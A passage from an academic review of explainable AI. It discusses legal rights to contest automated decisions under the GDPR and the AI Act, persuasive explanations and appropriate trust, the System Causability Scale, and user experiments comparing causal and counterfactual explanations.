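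Contesting software evidence can be hard even for professionals. In *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who defend, or help to defend, people in the US who cannot afford a lawyer. They asked about challenging forensic software such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. Several participants described prosecutors and software companies withdrawing the software evidence once a judge had allowed the defence to examine the tool rigorously. Participants also said that judges and jurors were uncritical of the software, and that experts were hard to find and pay for. Time was short too. Jin and Salehi cite a 2019 report that defenders in New Orleans had until recently had about seven minutes per client in minor cases. Better explanations might help with some of these problems, but they would not provide money, time or access to the software.

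Some people object to an algorithm being used at all. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Alfrink and colleagues, 2024) mentions the British students who protested in 2020 against algorithmic exam grades, with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". Explaining how the algorithm produced each grade would not have answered that objection.

Causal explanations can help when the person contesting a decision has access to the model. Russo (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Trustworthy AI*, describes neural networks that learn a causal diagram during training. Experts can inspect the diagram and change any arrow they object to, and the developers then build the corrected version back into the network. A borrower who was refused a loan could contest the decision this way only if the bank let her, or someone acting for her, inspect and change the diagram.

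### The right to contest in European law

The 2021 review misreads Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a right to explainability whenever an autonomous system makes a decision. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

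The regulation mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, part of its preamble. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) note in *The explanation dialogues* that scholars have intensely debated whether this amounts to a right. They argue that a right to contest presupposes some explanation, since people cannot otherwise check whether a decision was correct. The review thus missed the explicit right to contest, the part of Article 22 that would have best supported Moreira's position.

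The Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened the case for explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15, the right of access to one's data, entitled the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation of the model, and it does not require a causal model of the customer's life.

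State and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act adds an explicit right to an explanation of individual decisions that rely on the output of a high-risk AI system. This right, in Article 86, also covers decisions in which a human takes part, but the article creates no separate right to contest decisions. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) notes that texts such as the GDPR and the AI Act lack guidelines for turning their provisions into concrete system requirements.

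Current methods may also fall short of what lawyers expect. State and colleagues showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP scores and contrasting examples, then analysed nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on GDPR compliance were closely tied to whether an explanation helped people exercise their rights. The sample is small, but the results suggest that an explanation can be accurate about the model and still be inadequate for a legal challenge.

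### Persuasion and appropriate trust

At the end of their review, Chou and colleagues hope that sound explanations, storytelling and persuasive argument will lead to "powerful engines of persuasion". They recommend narratives because these can make a system more believable, which they expect to help achieve causability. The goal of persuasion conflicts with appropriate trust. People should become less willing to follow a prediction when it is wrong, but persuasion can make them more willing to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Asking for sound explanations, as Chou and colleagues do, gives some protection, but an explanation can describe a model faithfully and still make a convincing case for the model's mistake.

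In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how people respond to convincing explanations of wrong answers. Their 205 participants each saw 40 questions with an AI's answers, 10 right and 30 wrong. A language model wrote a short explanation to justify each answer. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based each rating on. In about 65% of cases, they relied on the explanation, and their trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. When they relied on their own knowledge instead, trust averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

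The comparison shows that persuasive explanations kept trust up when it should have fallen. It does not show that explanations raised trust in wrong answers, because every answer came with an explanation. The ratings also record only how much people said they trusted the answers, not whether they would have acted on them.

Fan and colleagues found that people trusted wrong answers more than right ones, by up to 0.91 points, when they came with some styles of explanation. Their design allows 126 combinations of styles, so the largest difference will partly reflect chance. The two most persuasive combinations both used citations or statistics in a neutral tone, much as an expert might. Trust in wrong answers was also about one point higher on hard questions, which people were less able to check themselves, than on easy ones.

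LINDA-BN had a better aim here, because its rules can lower a user's trust in a prediction as well as raise it. Designers of a persuasive interface could adopt the same aim and test whether users trust the model less when it is wrong.

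## Explanations fitted to the user

Chou and colleagues list five properties that they consider necessary for a system to promote causability. Its explanations should rest on a formal theory of causality, take the form of counterfactuals, and suit the person who receives them. The user should also be able to ask questions about an explanation, which the researchers call inference. Semantic annotations should add the domain knowledge and narrative that people need to make sense of a model's numbers. Chou and colleagues drew this list from the literature and did not test whether people understand less when one of the properties is missing.

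### Involving the user

Most counterfactual algorithms minimise a formula such as Wachter's, and Chou and colleagues object that this leaves the user out. They want people to contribute what they know about their own situation to the search. A loan applicant might say that she cannot change jobs before the summer, and the program would then look for a solution that relies on her savings.

Their example of inference is a doctor who knows that her patient has a fever and asks how this changes the explanation. They don't work the example through, but a Bayesian network could compute the answer. Suppose that 20% of patients with a certain cough have a bacterial infection, and that fever occurs in 80% of those with the infection and 20% of those without it. Out of 100 such patients, 16 have a fever and an infection, and another 16 have a fever without one. Entering the fever therefore raises the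 probability of infection from 20% to 50%, and infection may become the main reason for the system's advice.

This calculation needs only probabilities, so it belongs to Pearl's first level, association. The doctor would need a causal model to work out what would happen if she brought the fever down with a drug. The infection causes the fever and not the other way round, so the probability of infection would stay at 50%. A program that treated the lower temperature as ordinary evidence would wrongly reduce the probability to about 6%.

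Semantic annotation addresses the gap between a model's internal numbers and the terms people think in. A neural network may respond strongly to one patch of an X-ray, but a doctor wants to know what the patch shows, such as fluid in the lung, and why it matters. Chou and colleagues also want narratives, which are riskier because a believable story could hide a mistake that medical knowledge could help a doctor notice.

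Some existing interfaces have a few of these properties. Chou and colleagues describe the What-If Tool, which lets people explore how a model behaves when they change the data, and Outcome Explorer, an interactive interface for experts and non-experts that is built on a causal model. Moreira has since surveyed explainable user interfaces in medicine with Cálem and Jorge, in *Intelligent systems in healthcare* (2024). They point to a shortage of radiology services that affects more than half the world's population, and say that medical professionals' lack of trust is slowing the adoption of AI.

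The survey is a literature review, not an experiment with clinicians. Moreira's tests of LINDA-BN and her benchmark of counterfactual algorithms also used datasets rather than human participants, which is common. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), another literature review, reports that designers often treat the presentation of explanations as secondary, and that the resulting systems are not useful to their intended users.

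### Questioning a model in practice

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing inference. The study used neural networks that first estimate named features, called concepts, and then use them to make a prediction. For a skin image, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". Some users could change a concept with a slider and see whether the prediction changed.

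Twelve dermatology specialists and trainees each diagnosed ten skin images with a model's help. In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, each played 14 games of blackjack with a model suggesting moves. All the doctors and 52 of the players had sliders, but only seven doctors and 23 players used them. The players made 243 adjustments, 29 of which changed the model's suggestion.

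The sliders did not clearly improve decisions. Doctors who used them were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not, and the difference among the blackjack players was not statistically significant either. Just showing the concepts seems to have helped more. With the more accurate blackjack model, players who saw the concepts without sliders chose the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggested move. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

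Furby and colleagues also found that doctors agreed with the model's first answer in 65.6% of the cases where they used the sliders and 81.8% of the cases where they didn't. Because the model was right 70% of the time, the researchers conclude that the sliders helped doctors calibrate their trust. This is weak evidence of appropriate trust, because only the overall rate of agreement was closer to the model's accuracy, and the doctors' own accuracy barely differed between the two sets of cases.

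### Measuring causability with a questionnaire

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019) introduced the System Causability Scale in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* to measure how good an explanation is for its user. They modelled it on the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire from 1986. Users rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum divided by 50. The statements cover whether the data included the relevant causal factors and whether the explanations arrived in good time. They also cover whether the user understood the explanations without support, could change the level of detail and found no inconsistencies. Only one statement is directly about whether the explanations helped the user "to understand causality".

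To illustrate the scale, a doctor in Ottawa rated the Framingham Risk Tool, which estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from factors such as age, smoking and blood pressure. The ratings added up to 43, for a score of 0.86, and included the top rating of 5 for understanding causality. But the tool is a prediction model. One of its inputs is whether the patient receives treatment for high blood pressure. Treated patients may well have a higher risk than others, but stopping the treatment would not make them safer. Because the doctor already knew a lot about heart disease, the rating of 5 does not show whether they learned about such causes from the tool or already knew them.

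The total can also be high when an explanation fails on causality. If a user gave the lowest mark to both statements that mention causes and the highest to the other eight, the score would still be 0.84. Agreement is the favourable answer to all ten statements, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will raise the score. The usability scale reduces this problem by alternating positive and negative statements. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the ratings treats the steps between them as equal, although the step from "disagree" to "neutral" may not equal the step from "agree" to "strongly agree".

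Researchers have nevertheless adopted the scale, particularly in medicine. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which presents an Italian translation, mentions a study in which 11 pathologists tried a tool for predicting the course of tongue cancer and then filled in the questionnaire. Chou and colleagues found only one explanation framework based on causability, by Shin, who validated it with this scale. They criticise the framework for lacking a formal theory of causality. The scale does not test for such a theory, so a system can score well without having the property they consider most important.

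The study by Furby and colleagues shows how little we may learn from the scores. Blackjack players who received accurate suggestions and no explanations gave an average score of 0.74, the same as some groups that had concepts and sliders. On average, they even slightly agreed that the explanations had helped them understand causality. Furby and colleagues suggest that scores were similar because each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

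They also treat 0.68 as an average score, but that benchmark comes from the usability scale, where the average is 68 out of 100. The two scales have different ranges, so someone who answers "neutral" throughout scores 50 on the usability scale and 0.60 on the causability scale. A usability score of 68 converts to about 0.74 on the causability scale, so the doctors' score of 0.68 was below that benchmark.

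A self-report scale measures whether people think they understand causes. A doctor who draws the wrong conclusion from an explanation may be just as satisfied as one who draws the right one. To tell the two doctors apart, researchers have to give them a task with a known answer.

### Causal information can make decisions worse

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four such experiments, run online with US adults. In the first, 1,718 participants advised a student who wanted to avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. The correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet. Some participants saw only the question, while others also saw a short text or a diagram showing what causes weight gain. The share who answered correctly was 88.8% with no extra information, 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram.

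The second experiment was about managing type 2 diabetes, which most participants had never had to do, and the diagram helped people without diabetes. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants, with similar results. In *Causal information changes how we reason* (2025), Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues later tested 337 people on four questions about health and personal finance, and causal information again made the answers worse.

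| Experiment | Correct without causal information | Correct with a causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, weight | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, repeated | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, repeated | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Kleinberg and colleagues, four questions | 61.6% | 50.1% |

There is much less evidence about people who have diabetes. Eight of 13 answered correctly without the diagram and five of 10 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that causal information can do harm therefore comes mainly from topics that almost everyone knows something about, such as weight. In the fourth experiment, causal information also lowered the share of correct answers to a question about retirement savings, from 70.3% to 58.0%. Zheng and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on people's investment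 experience or on how much they thought they knew, so a simple split between novices and experienced people doesn't fit all the results.

The participants could read causal diagrams. On a made-up problem about switches and a conveyor belt, 92% of those with a diagram answered correctly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in combining a diagram with existing beliefs. In their third experiment, the diagram reduced the share of participants who felt very confident about the weight question from 82.6% to 69.5%, but raised the share for the diabetes question from 41.7% to 68.8%.

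Kleinberg and colleagues found some support for this idea when they asked people to explain their answers. Without causal information, people who cited prior knowledge or experience tended to do better, but this advantage disappeared when people saw a diagram. Among those who read a text, people whose beliefs partly matched it tended to do worse. These are correlations from an exploratory study, so they do not prove that the conflict with prior beliefs caused the mistakes.

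Chou and colleagues respond to the 2020 experiments by saying that the results were mixed and more work is needed. They suggest that cognitive biases or the way an interface presents explanations might account for the differences. They also say that causal information "did not improve" the decisions of people with prior knowledge, which understates the significant harm on the weight question. They still keep causality on their list of necessary properties.

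A better reply would start from their own requirement that explanations suit the user. Zheng and colleagues themselves suggest tailoring causal information to people's experience and beliefs. Kleinberg and colleagues cite later work in which showing only the relevant causal paths improved decisions, while extra information made them worse. A system could therefore calculate with a large causal model but show each person only a small part of it. For some people and some decisions, it may be best to show none of it.

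These experiments do not show what doctors need. Participants who had lived with diabetes were not medical experts, and in the fourth experiment they scored slightly lower on a test of diabetes knowledge than people without that experience. All the participants received general information about health or money, not an explanation of a machine's decision.

### Counterfactual and causal wording

Two studies did test explanations of a machine's decisions. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) showed 127 people the decisions of SafeLimit, a simulated app that judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive. One group saw counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk three units instead of four. Another group saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group saw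 only the decision. Participants guessed the app's answer for 40 people, with feedback after each guess, then judged 40 new cases without help.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group got about four more answers right out of 80 than the control group, which was the only significant difference in accuracy. People liked and trusted counterfactuals significantly more than causal statements, even though accuracy did not differ significantly between those two groups. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings alone would overestimate the advantage of counterfactuals.

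Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, used a similar app and added an unfamiliar one about handling chemicals. In their first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical, and counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions overall.

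The advantage depended on the outcome, though. Counterfactuals worked better for cases under the limit, and causal statements for cases over it. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn more when the explanation includes the bad outcome. A counterfactual includes it when the real outcome was good, because it describes how things could have gone wrong. If the same holds for loans, a refused applicant might learn more from hearing why the bank refused her than what would have led to approval. This is speculative, since nobody in the experiment had applied for a loan, but it complicates the demand that explanations always be counterfactual.

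Celar and Byrne then reversed every decision so that the apps were always wrong. People agreed with the wrong decisions less often about alcohol than about chemicals, and found the explanations about alcohol less helpful. Their knowledge of drinking protected them from trusting wrong decisions, as appropriate trust requires. Someone using an unfamiliar medical or financial model may not have that protection.

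In both studies, "causal" refers to the word "because". Neither study used a structural causal model to work out how changing one feature would affect the others. The results therefore provide little evidence about Chou and colleagues' central requirement. An experiment could test it by giving some borrowers an ordinary counterfactual and others one that accounts for the effect of income on savings, then comparing how well the two groups choose what to do.

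### Evaluation with and without users

Experiments that test counterfactual explanations on users are rare. Warren and colleagues cite a 2021 survey, led by their co-author Mark Keane, that covered 100 counterfactual methods in 117 papers. Only 21% of the papers tested a method on users, and about 7% tested the specific properties that were supposed to make it better. Developers mostly relied on intuition about what people find plausible or helpful.

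Moreira's most direct contribution to evaluation concerns tests that need no users. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), with Moreira as last author, identify 20 evaluation criteria from the literature in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. The guidelines, published in a journal in 2025, apply to post hoc explanations of single predictions from data in tables, such as loan applications. Velmurugan and colleagues warn that the evaluation method may distort the results for such data. For instance, a test that changes one column at a time can create applicants who could not exist, and the model's response to them may be a poor guide to how it treats real people.

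Chou and colleagues had already asked for standard tests at several levels, some with users and some without, so this approach need not be a step away from fitting explanations to users. The two kinds of test catch different faults. If a borrower reads in a LIME explanation that an extra $1,000 of income would add three points to her score, a developer can check the figure by raising the income in the bank's model. The borrower cannot do this, and she may be satisfied with a wrong figure. But the developer's check will not show whether she understands the explanation or would make a better decision because of it.

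It makes sense for developers to start with the tests that don't involve users, because these are cheap and can rule out explanations that misdescribe the model. They can then test the remaining explanations on the people who will use them, using both a task and a questionnaire. Good results on the 20 criteria cannot replace this second stage, since an explanation that describes the model accurately can still make someone's decision worse.
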